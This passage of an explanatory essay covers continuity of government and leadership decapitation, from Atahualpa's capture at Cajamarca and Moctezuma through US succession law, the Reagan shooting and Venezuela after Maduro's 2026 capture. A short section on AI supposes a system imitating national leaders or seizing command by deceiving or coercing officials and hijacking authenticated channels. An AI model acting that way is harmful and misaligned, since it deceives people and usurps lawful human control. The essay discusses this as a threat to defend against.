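# Continuity of government and devolved command as protection against the loss, capture or imitation of a state's leadership

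## What decapitation is, and how it worked at Cajamarca

Continuity of government refers to the plans a state makes to keep lawful authority and essential functions working after an attack or a disaster. Much of this planning guards against decapitation, which means disabling a state by killing, capturing or cutting off its centre, the ruler or small body whose orders the rest of the government and the armed forces obey. States name successors and keep them apart, and they let officials and field commanders act without orders from the capital. A few have delegated authority over nuclear weapons in advance. The seizure of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the killing of Iran's supreme leader made the subject current again in 2026.

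Most of these measures suit a central government that has stopped giving orders, but in one of the best-known decapitations in history the ruler kept giving them from captivity. On 16 November 1532 a small Spanish force seized the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca, in the highlands of northern Peru, and kept him alive for about eight months. For most of that time his subjects continued to obey him.

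### The ambush and the captive's orders

The eyewitness accounts all come from the winning side. Francisco de Xerez, secretary to the Spanish commander Francisco Pizarro, wrote the fullest one on Pizarro's orders. It is available in a modern Spanish edition, Lopez de Xerez (2019), *Verdadera relación de la conquista del Perú*, and in English, alongside other participants' reports, in Xeres, Astete and colleagues (1970), *Reports on the Discovery of Peru*. The commander's brother, Hernando Pizarro, gave his own version to Spanish judges in November 1533, in *Letter to the Royal Audience of Santo Domingo*. Both men had reasons to make the conquest look lawful, which may have influenced how they described Atahualpa's plots.

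According to Hernando, sixty horsemen and ninety foot soldiers left the coast. Atahualpa was camped outside Cajamarca with more than thirty thousand men, by the secretary's estimate. He had nearly won a civil war, as his generals had defeated and captured his brother Huáscar, who ruled from Cuzco. Atahualpa and the Spaniards had been exchanging gifts and messages for weeks, and the historian R. Alan Covey (2019) argues in *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca* that what happened next was the betrayal of a negotiation, not a battle.

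Pizarro hid his men in the buildings around the town square. He kept twenty with him to seize Atahualpa and ordered them to take him alive. Atahualpa arrived on a litter with five or six thousand attendants, who carried only slings and small darts under their shirts. A friar addressed him and handed him a religious book, which Atahualpa threw to the ground. Pizarro's men then fired their guns and charged on horseback. The attack lasted about half an hour. Xeres and colleagues put the dead at two thousand, among them the lords who carried the litter and several of Atahualpa's councillors. Pizarro was cut on the hand while shielding his prisoner, by a Spaniard's knife according to Hernando.

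The Inca army was still there the next morning. Hernando writes that its camp was as full as if nobody were missing. Pizarro told the people in the camp to go home, and Hernando mentions no resistance in his letter.

Atahualpa feared that the Spaniards would kill him, so he offered a ransom. Within two months, he would fill a room with gold up to a line one and a half times the height of a man, and fill it twice more with silver. The secretary gives the room's size as 22 feet by 17, while Hernando says it was 35 feet long. Messengers took the order to Atahualpa's captains in Cuzco, who were to send two thousand porters. The relay runners were still working, and Atahualpa said they could cover the distance in five days, against fifteen for a single man on foot. Chiefs came to Cajamarca, some of them lords of thirty thousand people, and kissed the prisoner's hands and feet. When Pizarro asked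 about rumours of troops gathering, Atahualpa replied that nobody in the country moved without his permission.

Atahualpa's orders also protected Spaniards far from Cajamarca. Pizarro sent three men to Cuzco with one of Atahualpa's brothers as escort, and told them to do no more than the escort allowed, in case the inhabitants killed them. The general Quizquis was holding the city with thirty thousand men, but the party still came back with seven hundred gold plates from the walls of one building. By late July 1533 the Spaniards had melted down and shared out 1,326,539 pesos of gold, by the count in Lopez de Xerez, along with more than fifty thousand marks of silver. Delivery took well over the promised two months, and Hernando says that reports of armed men moving were arriving daily by then. Long roads and tired porters explain some of the delay, and reluctance may also have contributed.

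### Huáscar and Chalcuchima

Two episodes from these months often serve as proof that the captive still commanded. Neither is quite as clean as the ransom.

Huáscar was already a prisoner of Atahualpa's generals when Pizarro reached Cajamarca. He died after the ambush, while an escort was marching him north. Accounts differ on whether Atahualpa ordered his death. A messenger told the Spaniards that the escort had killed Huáscar on hearing of Atahualpa's capture, and Atahualpa insisted that his captains had acted without his knowledge. Hernando Pizarro says that Atahualpa sent the order because he feared the Spaniards would put Huáscar back in power. A chapter heading in Project Gutenberg's text of Pedro Sarmiento de Gamboa's *History of the Incas* also states that Atahualpa ordered the death while captive. It seems more likely that he did give the order, although blaming him also suited the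 Spaniards.

If Atahualpa did order Huáscar's death, he was using the line of command for his own ends, and his captors failed to stop him. Pizarro wanted Huáscar alive. When he heard of the death, he said it was untrue and threatened to execute Atahualpa unless the escort brought Huáscar in alive. So a captured centre, meaning a genuine leadership that still issues orders while somebody else controls it, may be only partly under control. The killing also did the Incas' cause lasting harm, because it removed the man with the best claim to replace Atahualpa.

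The general Chalcuchima held Jauja, on the road between Cajamarca and Cuzco, with a reported thirty-five thousand men. Hernando Pizarro went to fetch him with a couple of dozen soldiers. Chalcuchima promised to meet him on the way but stayed in Jauja. When Hernando arrived, Chalcuchima explained that Atahualpa had ordered him to stay, that he would not dare to leave without a new order, and that the newly conquered country would rebel if he left. Hernando argued with him at length. The next morning Chalcuchima gave in and left another captain in charge of the troops.

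His coming is therefore not evidence that he obeyed a summons from Atahualpa. If he was telling the truth, an order from Atahualpa had kept him away, and he followed it for weeks despite messages from the Spaniards, until they pressed him in person. The party left Jauja on 20 March 1533. The Spanish text gives 25 May as the date it reached Cajamarca, but the English edition's translator corrects this to 25 April, which fits the day-by-day itinerary better.

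Chalcuchima's behaviour on arrival is better evidence. Miguel de Estete, the inspector who travelled with Hernando, watched him take a load from one of his porters, put it on his own back as custom required before an Inca lord, and go in to the prisoner. He thanked the sun for letting him see Atahualpa again and kissed his face, hands and feet, weeping. Atahualpa did not look at him. Whatever the general's reason for coming to Cajamarca, he still regarded the captive Atahualpa as his lord.

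### What the captors gained

Atahualpa was much more useful to Pizarro alive than dead. As a captive, he brought in treasure without a campaign to collect it and gave Spanish parties safe passage through country that large armies held. Holding him also gave Pizarro time for reinforcements to arrive. Six ships had meanwhile brought 150 more Spaniards and 84 horses to the coast, about as many men as Pizarro had started with, and his partner Diego de Almagro led a contingent of them into Cajamarca on 14 April 1533.

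The arrangement ended when the Spaniards came to believe that Atahualpa was using his orders against them. A local chief told Pizarro that Atahualpa had commanded an army from Quito to come and free him. Pizarro had Atahualpa strangled. The secretary reasoned that the army would scatter once its ruler was dead, but Covey finds little evidence of a plot. Pizarro at once installed another son of the old Inca and told the assembled lords to obey him as they had obeyed Atahualpa. He evidently wanted a ruler on the throne who would take instructions.

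Cajamarca is limited evidence of what decapitation can achieve. Covey points out that Huáscar was the acknowledged Inca and that Atahualpa was a provincial governor in revolt, as the Spaniards knew before they met him. They had taken a hostage, as Spanish forces had recently done with the king of France and the pope, and did not think they had conquered an empire. They exploited the obedience of one side in a civil war, and some of that obedience came from fear of what Atahualpa's armies had done to towns that resisted. The capture gave Pizarro a hold over those who already obeyed Atahualpa, but conquering the rest of Peru took decades longer.

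### The Mexica change rulers

Thirteen years earlier, in November 1519, Hernán Cortés had taken the Mexica (Aztec) ruler Moctezuma prisoner in his own capital, Tenochtitlan. For some months Moctezuma gave orders for his captor, much as Atahualpa later did. At Cortés's insistence Moctezuma summoned Qualpopoca, a commander who had killed Spaniards near the coast, and Cortés burned the man alive in front of the main temple. Moctezuma also ordered the arrest of Cacamatzin, the ruler of the allied city of Texcoco.

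That hold broke in 1520. In May, Cortés's deputy Pedro de Alvarado attacked the crowd at a religious festival, and the city rebelled. Led by Cuitláhuac, a kinsman of Moctezuma, the Mexica drove the Spaniards out at the end of June. Moctezuma died in the Spaniards' last days in the city. According to Spanish accounts, stones thrown by his own people killed him; according to indigenous accounts, the Spaniards were responsible. The sources also disagree on whether Cuitláhuac formally became ruler before or after Moctezuma's death. Bernal Díaz, a soldier under Cortés, wrote that the chiefs told Moctezuma they had already replaced him with a kinsman. Even if Cuitláhuac formally became ruler later, the city had stopped obeying Moctezuma before he died.

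The Mexica could replace a captive ruler more easily than the Incas could, because their nobles chose each ruler from the royal family and a suitable candidate, Cuitláhuac, was free. Atahualpa's rival Huáscar was dead. Refusing to obey Moctezuma deprived Cortés of his best means of controlling the Mexica, but it did not save their state. Cuitláhuac ruled for eighty days before dying of smallpox, and Tenochtitlan fell to Cortés and his indigenous allies in August 1521, under Cuitláhuac's successor, Cuauhtémoc.

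### Four ways to lose a centre

An enemy can kill a state's leaders, cut them off, capture them or imitate them. Imitating them means issuing false orders that subordinates believe come from the real leadership. For a general in the provinces, these attacks differ in what orders, if any, he receives.

| The centre is | What subordinates see | What could alert them |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | Silence, then a known vacancy | News of the death |
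| Cut off | Silence, with no word on whether anyone is alive | Missed messages and dead lines |
| Captured | Orders from the usual person in the usual form | News of the capture, or orders that make no sense for the state |
| Imitated | Orders that look normal, perhaps alongside contrary ones | A failed check, or a denial from the real leaders |

In the first hours after contact is lost, people outside the leadership cannot tell whether a leader is dead or only isolated. If they treat an isolated leader as dead, that leader may regain contact after a successor has taken over, leaving the state with two leaders.

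Atahualpa's generals knew that he was a prisoner, and chiefs saw him under guard, but they obeyed him anyway. Knowing that a leader has been captured is evidently not enough to stop people from obeying him if nobody has settled beforehand that a captive's orders no longer count. Some governments later tried to settle this with wartime rules.

Lopez de Xerez also claims that after Pizarro put a chain around his neck, Atahualpa sent false word to the approaching army that the Spaniards had killed him, and the army drew back. Atahualpa then sent a second message saying that he was alive and ordering an attack. The story may well have been invented to justify his execution. It is still plausible that an army days away would act on the last news it had of its ruler, whether or not it was true.

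### The planners' terms

Modern planning developed mainly from the fear that a nuclear attack would kill leaders or cut off their communications, and its vocabulary reflects that. The broadest term is continuity of government. In Executive Order 10346, for example, US President Truman told federal departments to plan how to carry on their essential functions, in the capital and elsewhere, during an emergency.

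Succession is the rule that determines who takes over an office when its holder is dead, absent or unable to act. In the United States, the presidency passes to the vice president, or to the Speaker of the House if the vice president cannot serve.

Delegation is narrower. An office-holder lends out some authority but stays in office and can take that authority back. Chalcuchima delegated when he left another captain in command at Jauja. *Continuity of Government*, a 1998 page from the Federation of American Scientists, holds that delegation cannot preserve the presidency and that only a line of succession can. This is probably because a delegate acts on someone else's behalf, and without a president there is no one to act for.

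Devolution means transferring an organisation's authority and work to people elsewhere when its headquarters cannot act. For example, a regional office might take over a ministry's legal powers after a bomb destroys the ministry. Authentication means checking that an order comes from its stated sender, as when a missile crew compares the code in a message with one locked in its own safe.

These tools do rather little when a leader is captured. The office is not vacant, so succession never starts. Devolution takes effect only when headquarters fails, but the captured leader's headquarters is still sending orders. He can also revoke what he delegated. Authentication is worse than useless, because it correctly confirms that his orders are genuine. Atahualpa's instructions to Cuzco would have passed any test of who had sent them.

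### Two questions about AI

How well the same measures would protect a state against artificial intelligence depends on whether the AI imitates the state's leadership or seizes control of it. An AI imitating the leadership might copy a president's voice and face, or forge written orders, while the real president is unharmed. An AI could seize control by coercing or deceiving officeholders, or by taking over the systems they use to give orders. Its orders would then go out through the proper channels with valid codes.

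If an imitator issues a false order, the state's leaders are still free to deny it, provided they find out in time and can reach the people who received it. Better authentication helps directly in this case. If an AI has seized command, no free leaders may be left to deny its orders, and strong authentication helps the AI because recipients will trust what it sends. It would then help to have people outside the centre who are ready to stop obeying it and have somebody else to turn to, which is closer to what the Mexica chose.

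The two defences also interfere with each other. If a commander will disregard a genuine order on learning that the leadership has fallen under hostile control, an imitator no longer needs to forge orders. It can block genuine ones with a convincing false report that the president has been captured.

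## Naming successors and keeping them apart

The Mexica could replace Moctezuma because their nobles had an accepted way of choosing another ruler. Modern states put their succession rules in writing. A succession rule needs a list of people, an event that triggers it, somebody with authority to declare that the event has happened, and a way for the original office-holder to return. In practice, the declaration tends to cause more trouble than the list, though public argument is mostly about the list. Declarations are especially difficult after a capture, when the office-holder is alive and may insist that their authority is unchanged.

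### How the American rules work

In the United States, the vice president becomes president if the president dies, resigns or loses office through impeachment. Section 1 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment to the Constitution, which the states ratified in 1967, sets this rule. Section 2 lets a president fill an empty vice presidency with the approval of both houses of Congress. Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford each used Section 2 once.

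If the presidency and vice presidency are both vacant, the Presidential Succession Act of 1947 applies. *Presidential Succession* (Neale, 2020), a research report for Congress, sets out the order. The Speaker of the House of Representatives comes first, then the president pro tempore of the Senate, who by custom is the majority party's longest-serving senator. The heads of the fifteen executive departments follow, in the order Congress created the departments, from State to Homeland Security. Including the vice president, there are eighteen successors, and nobody below the vice president has ever had to serve.

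The US Presidential Succession Act of 1947 requires successors to give up their old jobs. A Speaker has to resign from the House before acting as president, and a Cabinet member's oath as president counts as resignation from the Cabinet. If a Cabinet member takes over, a qualified Speaker or president pro tempore can displace them at any time, which Americans call bumping.

The text reproduced in Justia's *Vacancy in offices of both President and Vice President* (2024) lists death, resignation, removal, inability and failure to qualify as the triggers for succession. Most are easy to establish, but inability is harder, and Sections 3 and 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment deal with it.

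Under Section 3 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment, a president writes to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate declaring that he is unable to do the job. The vice president then acts as president until the president writes again to say that he is able to resume. Presidents have used this when under anaesthetic for planned medical procedures.

Section 4 covers a president who cannot or will not step aside. Just Security's *How the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Applies Today* (2026), an article from a Yale Law School clinic, explains the procedure. The vice president and eight of the fifteen department heads declare in writing that the president is unable to serve, and the vice president takes over at once. If the president replies that no inability exists, the vice president and department heads have four days to repeat their claim. If they do, the vice president stays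 in charge and Congress has 21 days to decide. Keeping the president out takes two-thirds of the members present in each house, and if either house falls short, the president resumes power immediately. No vice president has invoked Section 4.

All of this assumes a living vice president. The Continuity of Government Commission's *The Continuity of the Presidency*, a 2009 report by a private group of former officials and scholars, presents an invented scenario without one, in which an airliner hits the Capitol during the president's annual State of the Union address. The secretary of agriculture, who has stayed away, is the only successor anyone can find. He hesitates because someone ahead of him in the line of succession may be alive under the rubble, but takes the oath at 11 p.m. Rescuers find the Speaker, who replaces him at noon the next day. The president then wakes up in hospital, takes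 the job back and soon falls into a coma.

By that point the secretary and the Speaker have both resigned the posts that put them in line, so neither can serve again. An undersecretary of state takes the oath, although lawyers dispute whether acting department heads count as successors. The few surviving House members consider electing a new Speaker, who could take over from the undersecretary. The Continuity of Government Commission wanted reform and wrote a scenario full of bad luck, but the legal gaps it describes are real. The 1947 Act has no procedure for declaring a president unable to serve when the vice president is dead, and none for handing power back afterwards.

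### Whether capture counts as inability

The Amendment does not define inability, but its drafters had capture in mind. *Presidential Inability and Subjective Meaning* (Gustafson, 2009) reviews the congressional record, in which Senator Birch Bayh, the chief sponsor, told a 1965 hearing that the measure would deal with any type of inability, including a breakdown in communications and "capture by the enemy". John Feerick, a lawyer who helped draft the Amendment, recalled that the group considered a president who "might be kidnapped or captured" (quoted in Bunk's *Could the 25th Amendment Be Trump’s Downfall?*).

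Bayh later narrowed his definition. He told the Senate that "unable" in Section 4 meant unable to make or communicate decisions about one's own competence to serve. According to Gustafson, Senator Robert Kennedy had privately suggested this wording to him and was worried that a looser definition would make a coup easier. A kidnapped president who is cut off from all communication meets even this narrow test, but one whose kidnappers put him on television may not, since he is plainly communicating. In the final debate Bayh accepted a second form of total inability, a physical or mental inability to exercise the powers of the office, which fits the televised hostage somewhat better. The Yale reading of "unable" also includes kidnapping. A vice president would therefore have decent but not certain legal grounds for taking over from a captive president who can still communicate.

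The procedure is more worrying than the definition. Suppose captors want a president to keep governing on their behalf, and the vice president and eight department heads declare him unable. The captors can dictate a letter to Congress saying he is well. The vice president then needs two-thirds of both houses, so if all hundred senators vote, 34 of them can return the presidency to a hostage. That seems unlikely if the captors are a foreign enemy, but more likely if they are Americans or if some members of Congress like the orders the captive has been giving.

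Section 3 offers even less protection. Gustafson discusses letters in which a president declares in advance that the vice president should take over under some future condition, which could include kidnapping. The text might not allow such letters. Even if it does, a president can end a Section 3 transfer by sending another letter, and a captor could quickly force the president to send one. The vice president would then have to start again under Section 4.

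### Arguments about who is in the line

The oldest complaint about the American line of succession is that it includes congressional leaders. An Act of 1792 put the president pro tempore and the Speaker directly after the vice president. Feerick suspects that the Senate's majority wanted to keep Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, from becoming president. President James Garfield died in 1881, 79 days after he was shot, and both congressional posts were vacant throughout that time. In 1886 Congress replaced the congressional leaders in the line with Cabinet members.

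Harry Truman persuaded Congress to put its own leaders back ahead of the cabinet in the line of succession. He had become president on Franklin Roosevelt's death and had no vice president, so the secretary of state he appointed would be next in line. He thought that no president in a democracy should have the power to choose a successor, and that the Speaker came closest to having a national mandate. Critics reply that voters in only one district elect the Speaker to Congress.

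It is also unclear whether the Constitution allows members of Congress to be in the line of succession. It lets Congress choose an "officer" to act as president, but forbids anyone who holds an office under the United States to sit in Congress. The lawyer Miller Baker told a Senate hearing in 2003 that members of Congress therefore cannot be officers, and James Madison had also thought them ineligible in 1792. Howard Wasserman, a law professor, replied at the same hearing that the succession clause uses only the word "officer", while other clauses use "officers of the United States", so the shorter term may well be broad enough to include a Speaker. Neither argument is conclusive, and the question would be awkward to litigate after an attack, while an acting president waited for the answer.

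The political objections seem stronger. Neale counts 42 years out of 73 in which one party held the presidency and the other held at least one house of Congress. In many of those years, an assassin who killed two people could have changed the party in power. Ornstein and Marshall, in *Our Perilous Succession Process*, add that congressional leaders have a conflict of interest. When the Senate tried President Andrew Johnson in 1868, its president pro tempore, Benjamin Wade, voted to convict him, although a conviction would have made Wade president. The Senate acquitted Johnson by one vote. Bumping creates a similar problem, because a Speaker could threaten to take the job from an acting president who refused to cooperate. Congress had a practical reason for allowing bumping in 1947, since the Speaker might have been far from Washington when the country needed a president.

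Ornstein and Marshall would prefer to remove congressional leaders from the line of succession. Failing that, they would put the House and Senate leaders of the president's own party next after the vice president. This would keep Truman's principle that elected officials come first, and an assassin could no longer change the party in power.

Critics also object that all the successors work in one city. The 2009 commission proposed four or five additional successors who would live outside Washington, and a special election within five months if both top offices fell vacant in the first half of a term. One objection is that few Americans would recognise these people, and an unknown president may struggle to be obeyed. The commission's own scenario raises the same concern about the secretary of agriculture, who at least runs a department. Presidents could avoid this problem by naming governors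 or well-known former officials. When Ornstein helped revive the commission in 2022, the new commission proposed a line made up only of the vice president and the Cabinet. Congress has adopted neither plan. Its one change to the line since the attacks of 11 September 2001 was to add the secretary of homeland security, who also works in Washington.

### The designated survivor

Congress has left the presidential line of succession based in Washington, so the main precaution is to keep its members from all being in the same room. For the State of the Union, the president sends one Cabinet member, the designated survivor, elsewhere. Sullivan (2026) reports for Reuters that presidents have most often chosen the secretary of agriculture. Donald Trump chose the veterans affairs secretary, Doug Collins, in both 2025 and 2026.

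An example with invented figures shows why one successor's absence matters so much. Suppose an attack gives each of the eighteen successors a 50 per cent chance of dying. If they are in different places and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die is one half to the power of eighteen, or about 4 in a million. If they are all in one room that has a 50 per cent chance of being destroyed, that chance is one half.

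| Arrangement (invented figures) | Chance that all eighteen die |
|---|---|
| Eighteen separate places, each with a 50% risk | About 4 in a million |
| All in one room with a 50% risk | 50% |
| Seventeen in the room, one elsewhere with a separate 50% risk | 25% |
| Seventeen in the room, one at a guarded site with a 1% risk | 0.5% |
| Eighteen separate places in one city, plus a 10% chance that a single weapon destroys the city | Just over 10% |

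On average, nine successors die in each of the first two cases. Dispersal therefore saves no lives in this example, but it makes a total loss extremely unlikely. This benefit depends on the risks being independent and quickly disappears if they are not, as the last row shows. For example, spreading successors across eighteen buildings in Washington protects them well against a gunman but poorly against a nuclear weapon. Some states also plan for the possibility that nobody on the list survives, as Britain does with sealed letters to its submarine commanders.

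Dispersing successors also makes it harder to establish who is in charge after an attack. If eighteen scattered successors are attacked, about half will probably survive, some of them out of contact, and somebody has to find out which survivor ranks highest. Waiting for the answer may be dangerous, but acting before it is known may leave two people claiming the presidency. A single designated survivor at a guarded site with good communications is much easier to find.

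The custom covers only some events. On 25 April 2026 a gunman attacked the White House Correspondents' Association dinner at the Washington Hilton. Trump attended with the vice president, the Speaker and much of the Cabinet, and nobody was the designated survivor. According to the Washington Examiner's *WHCA shooting exposes concerns over line of succession, Cabinet presence* (2026), the White House press secretary explained that several Cabinet members in the line of succession were absent anyway. Ornstein and Marshall write that the only absentee was the president pro tempore, Charles Grassley, who was 92. Grassley outranks the whole Cabinet, so on either account he would have become acting president if everyone in the ballroom had died. Matthews, Abdelwahab and colleagues report for CNN that some Secret Service officials were already reluctant to have the president and vice president attend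 events together away from the White House.

### The afternoon Reagan was shot

On 30 March 1981, John Hinckley shot President Ronald Reagan in the chest outside the same hotel. The vice president, George Bush, was on a plane over Texas without a secure voice link to the White House. Senior officials gathered in the Situation Room while Reagan was in surgery under general anaesthetic.

A White House spokesman told reporters on live television that he could not say who was running the government. The secretary of state, Alexander Haig, hurried to the podium, out of breath, and announced, "I am in control here". He also said that the constitutional order was the president, the vice president and then the secretary of state. That had been the order under the 1886 Act, but Congress had replaced that act in 1947, and in 1981 the Speaker and the president pro tempore both came before him. He added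 that no alert measures were necessary, but the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had already raised the readiness of some bomber crews. The two men argued about it afterwards in the Situation Room.

When Haig said he was in control pending the vice president's return, he may have meant only that he was managing the crisis at the White House. Both the president and the vice president were alive, so the order of succession mattered little that day. The problem was that Reagan was unconscious for several hours and nobody declared him incapacitated. White House lawyers had the papers for a transfer of power, but an aide locked them in his safe. Bush landed in the early evening and never became acting president.

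Whether Section 4 applied is disputed. Gustafson cites Herbert Abrams, a scholar who wrote a book about the shooting, as holding that a vice president may use Section 4 whenever a president goes under general anaesthetic without first using Section 3. Bayh had told the Senate that he was not thinking of a president having anaesthetic at the dentist. Emergency surgery on a bullet wound is surely a stronger case, especially with the vice president in the air and the Cabinet arguing about bomber crews. Reagan's aides were still reluctant to transfer power, because doing so would have revealed how badly hurt he was.

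### Venezuela after the raid of 3 January 2026

Venezuela provides the best modern test of a succession rule against capture. In the early hours of 3 January 2026, the United States sent 150 aircraft against targets in Caracas. Army commandos and CIA officers seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, and flew them to a warship and then to New York. This account follows the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Maduro’s Capture and Venezuela’s Uncertain Future* (2026). The European Union's asylum agency reports that 32 Cuban military personnel and at least 47 members of the Venezuelan security forces were killed (EUAA, 2026).

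Venezuela's constitution provides for absolute and temporary absences of the president but does not mention capture by a foreign army. An absence is absolute if, for example, the president dies, resigns or loses office. If that happens in the first four years of a term, as it would have here, the country must hold an election within thirty days. A temporary absence requires no election, and the vice president fills in for up to ninety days, which the National Assembly may extend by another ninety.

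Within hours, the supreme court's constitutional chamber described Maduro's absence as forced, treated it as temporary, and ordered the vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take over. The ruling is defensible, because Maduro was alive and might return, and a country has good reason not to let an enemy remove its president by kidnapping him. But the judges were allies of the government, and the ruling also benefited it. An election within thirty days would probably have removed the government from power, since by the Council on Foreign Relations' account the opposition candidate, Edmundo González Urrutia, had won the 2024 presidential election and Maduro had kept him out of office.

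Rodríguez took the oath before the National Assembly on 5 January. The same day, Maduro pleaded not guilty to drug and weapons charges in a New York court and insisted that he was still president, which was arguably true under the supreme court's ruling.

Trump had meanwhile announced that the United States would "run" Venezuela. He told *The Atlantic* that Rodríguez would face worse consequences than Maduro if she did not do what was right. She condemned the raid but within days offered to work with Washington. On 7 January the US energy secretary said his government would oversee sales of Venezuelan oil indefinitely, and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, set out a plan for stabilisation, recovery and eventually a political transition, with sanctions relief along the way. The two countries restored diplomatic relations in March after a seven-year break, and Trump recognised Rodríguez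 as president.

She also used those months to strengthen her control of the government. In March she dismissed several senior commanders and seven ministers, including the defence minister, Vladimir Padrino López. She replaced the heads of the presidential guard and military counterintelligence too. Her new defence minister, Gustavo González López, had run an intelligence service with a record of repression and was still under US sanctions.

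The election has not been held. Trump rejected the thirty-day timetable from the start, and in April Diosdado Cabello, a powerful figure in the ruling party whom US prosecutors had charged alongside Maduro, said Venezuelans would vote "when the time is right". The 180 days the constitution allows for a temporary absence ran out in early July. Lombardi (2026), in *Delcy Rodríguez como encargada del régimen acentúa la crisis institucional en Venezuela*, cites jurists who said Rodríguez then had to leave office and the country had to vote, but she stayed. According to MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026), she promised elections under a "renewed" electoral authority in late October but gave no date. Mann (2026), in *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open*, reports that she told *The New Yorker* she had never wanted to take part in elections, then answered "I don't know" when asked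 about running. Lopez (2026), in *Maduro's Successor Calls Raid a New Start*, reports that by 8 December she was calling Maduro's capture the start of a transformation, and there was still no date for a presidential vote.

### What the Venezuelan rule preserved

The succession in Venezuela worked as continuity of government in the planners' sense. The country was never without a head of government for more than a few hours. Rodríguez was able to dismiss a defence minister and senior commanders within three months, which suggests that the armed forces accepted her authority.

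It preserved the governing party's hold on the state much better than it preserved the country's independence or its voters' rights. Even so, in a March survey cited by EUAA, 52 per cent of respondents said civil liberties had expanded since the intervention, while 30 per cent said they had shrunk. A Venezuelan the agency interviewed in May agreed that parties and civic groups were active again, but warned that the machinery of repression was intact.

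The rule also gave the United States a partner in Caracas. Pizarro had to install a new Inca himself, whereas Venezuela's supreme court named a successor on the day of the raid. She already knew the ministries and the generals, and she could see from Maduro's capture what Washington could do to her. The Americans did not need to rule through their prisoner, and nothing suggests that anyone in Caracas took orders from him.

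The succession rule may only partly explain the partnership between Washington and Rodríguez. Military force and control of oil sales would have given Washington strong leverage over whoever ended up in charge. The Trump administration could have backed the opposition but chose not to because it doubted that the opposition could control the army. Rodríguez also pursues her own ends while working with Washington, much as Atahualpa did while sending Pizarro gold. She has put off the vote and promoted a general whom the United States still sanctions. Without a clear successor, though, Washington would probably have had to bargain with several rivals at once, or fight some of them, so the rule made the partnership quicker and easier to establish.

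Longer lists and guarded sites would not have changed this, since it suited the captors to have the successor alive and in office. How the law classified the absence mattered far more. The court could call Maduro's absence temporary because he was alive, an option nobody had in Iran, where the supreme leader was dead. A constitution could instead treat capture as an absolute absence and require a prompt election, which would stop a deputy from governing indefinitely in a prisoner's name. But then a foreign power could remove any elected president by kidnapping, and the election would take place with its warships offshore. Under the American rules, too, a vice president could act for a silent captive until the end of the term, because the deadlines in Section 4 start to run only when the president disputes the declaration.

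## Letting agencies and field commanders act without the capital

A successor sworn in at a guarded site still needs departments and forces that can carry out orders, but may be unable to reach them for the first few hours. Governments therefore arrange for agencies and commanders to act on their own. Planners have to decide in advance which work cannot wait, who may do it and what event allows them to start. The United States has set out these rules in great detail for its civil departments. Iran made similar arrangements for its armed forces and had to rely on them in 2026.

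### How an American department prepares

American continuity planning seems to have begun with a relocation plan that President Eisenhower issued in 1955, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Continuity Policy* (2007). The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024), written for the whole executive branch, now contains the working rules for civil departments.

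A department first lists its essential functions, the duties in its legal charter that it cannot put off even in a disaster. It then marks the ones that must never stop because they support one of eight national functions, such as keeping all three branches of government working, defending the country and protecting the economy. Staff work out which people, equipment, records and buildings each essential function depends on, and look for single points of failure. They might find that only one office can approve the monthly pension payments.

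The department then writes orders of succession for its leadership posts. Each must list at least three successors, by position instead of by name. Where possible, the most important departments must include somebody who works far from headquarters. On paper, this makes their successors more geographically dispersed than those in the presidential line.

An official who is next in line does not automatically have the legal power to sign contracts or commit funds, so departments also write delegations of authority. FEMA wants each delegation to specify what the official may do, what starts and ends the authority, how the official will be notified, and whether the official can pass it on. The officials have to train on these limits every year.

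One group of staff also prepares to leave headquarters for an alternate site, where it must be working within 12 hours and may have to stay for 30 days. If that group is dead or cannot travel, a second team, already employed at a distant office and trained for the purpose, takes over the department's legal powers. This is called devolution, and it can cover all of the department's functions or only selected ones.

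These plans have two kinds of trigger. An active trigger is a decision by the White House or the department's leaders. A passive trigger is for when no leader is available to decide, and staff act once conditions written down in advance are met. For example, a regional office might take over after losing all contact with headquarters for a set number of hours. Such a trigger would never take effect if headquarters were captured but its telephones were still answered, and a long network failure could set it off by mistake.

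The last step is reconstitution, the return to normal. A manager, ideally one with no other emergency role, assesses the damage to buildings, staff and records, finds new premises if necessary and hires replacements. The devolution plan must also include a written procedure for returning authority to the original office, which the 1947 succession law lacks for presidents.

### Why the Pentagon would rather not move people

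Relocation works only if the people who do a job every day survive the attack, learn that the plan is in force, travel through the chaos that follows and start work in an unfamiliar building. The Department of Defense's *DoD Continuity Policy* (2024) tells the armed services and defence agencies to rely less on moving staff after an incident and to adopt "a full-time posture of distribution and devolution". In a distributed organisation, people at several sites share the work on ordinary days, so if one site is lost, staff at the others already have the passwords, records and practice they need to continue.

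The main argument for keeping backup sites staffed and in daily use is speed. The Pentagon wants its essential functions restored as close to immediately as possible, and within 12 hours at most, which is difficult if staff start moving only after a surprise attack. Daily use also exposes faults that an annual exercise at an empty bunker might miss.

FEMA acknowledges that some operations cannot be distributed across sites, and that spreading the work may simply move the risk elsewhere. Distribution also adds buildings to guard and communication links to maintain. If all the sites use the same computer network, one cyberattack can disable them together. The Pentagon has therefore kept relocation as a second option, including plans to fly selected people out of Washington. It also requires the Senate-confirmed officials in line to replace the defence secretary to report their location every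 week.

Policy has since moved slowly in the same direction. On 19 January 2025, his last full day in office, President Biden issued a new national continuity memorandum, and the White House's *Executive Order on the Partial Revocation of Executive Order 13961* (2025) adjusted an older order to fit it. Two months later, President Trump ordered a review of that memorandum and all other continuity policies in the White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), with recommendations due in 180 days. The order described the functions that federal planners worked through as "overlapping and overbroad", which is a fair description of FEMA's scheme.

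The same order set a 90-day deadline for a national resilience strategy, which came out about a year late. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) calls for command and control distributed across the regions of the United States, so that the president can always carry out his duties. It gives no sites, budget or deadline for this. It also tells planners to focus on realistic risks and avoid "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". An official looking for savings could put the destruction of Washington's leadership in that category, although Venezuela and Iran had both lost their leaders to foreign attack in the first three months of the year.

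Much of the strategy aims to shift responsibility to the states, mainly to save federal money on storms and other routine disasters. That shift might still help if a president were captured. A governor's authority comes from the state's constitution and voters, so a captive president could not cancel it with a letter, as could happen with a federal official's delegated power.

### The morning of 11 September 2001

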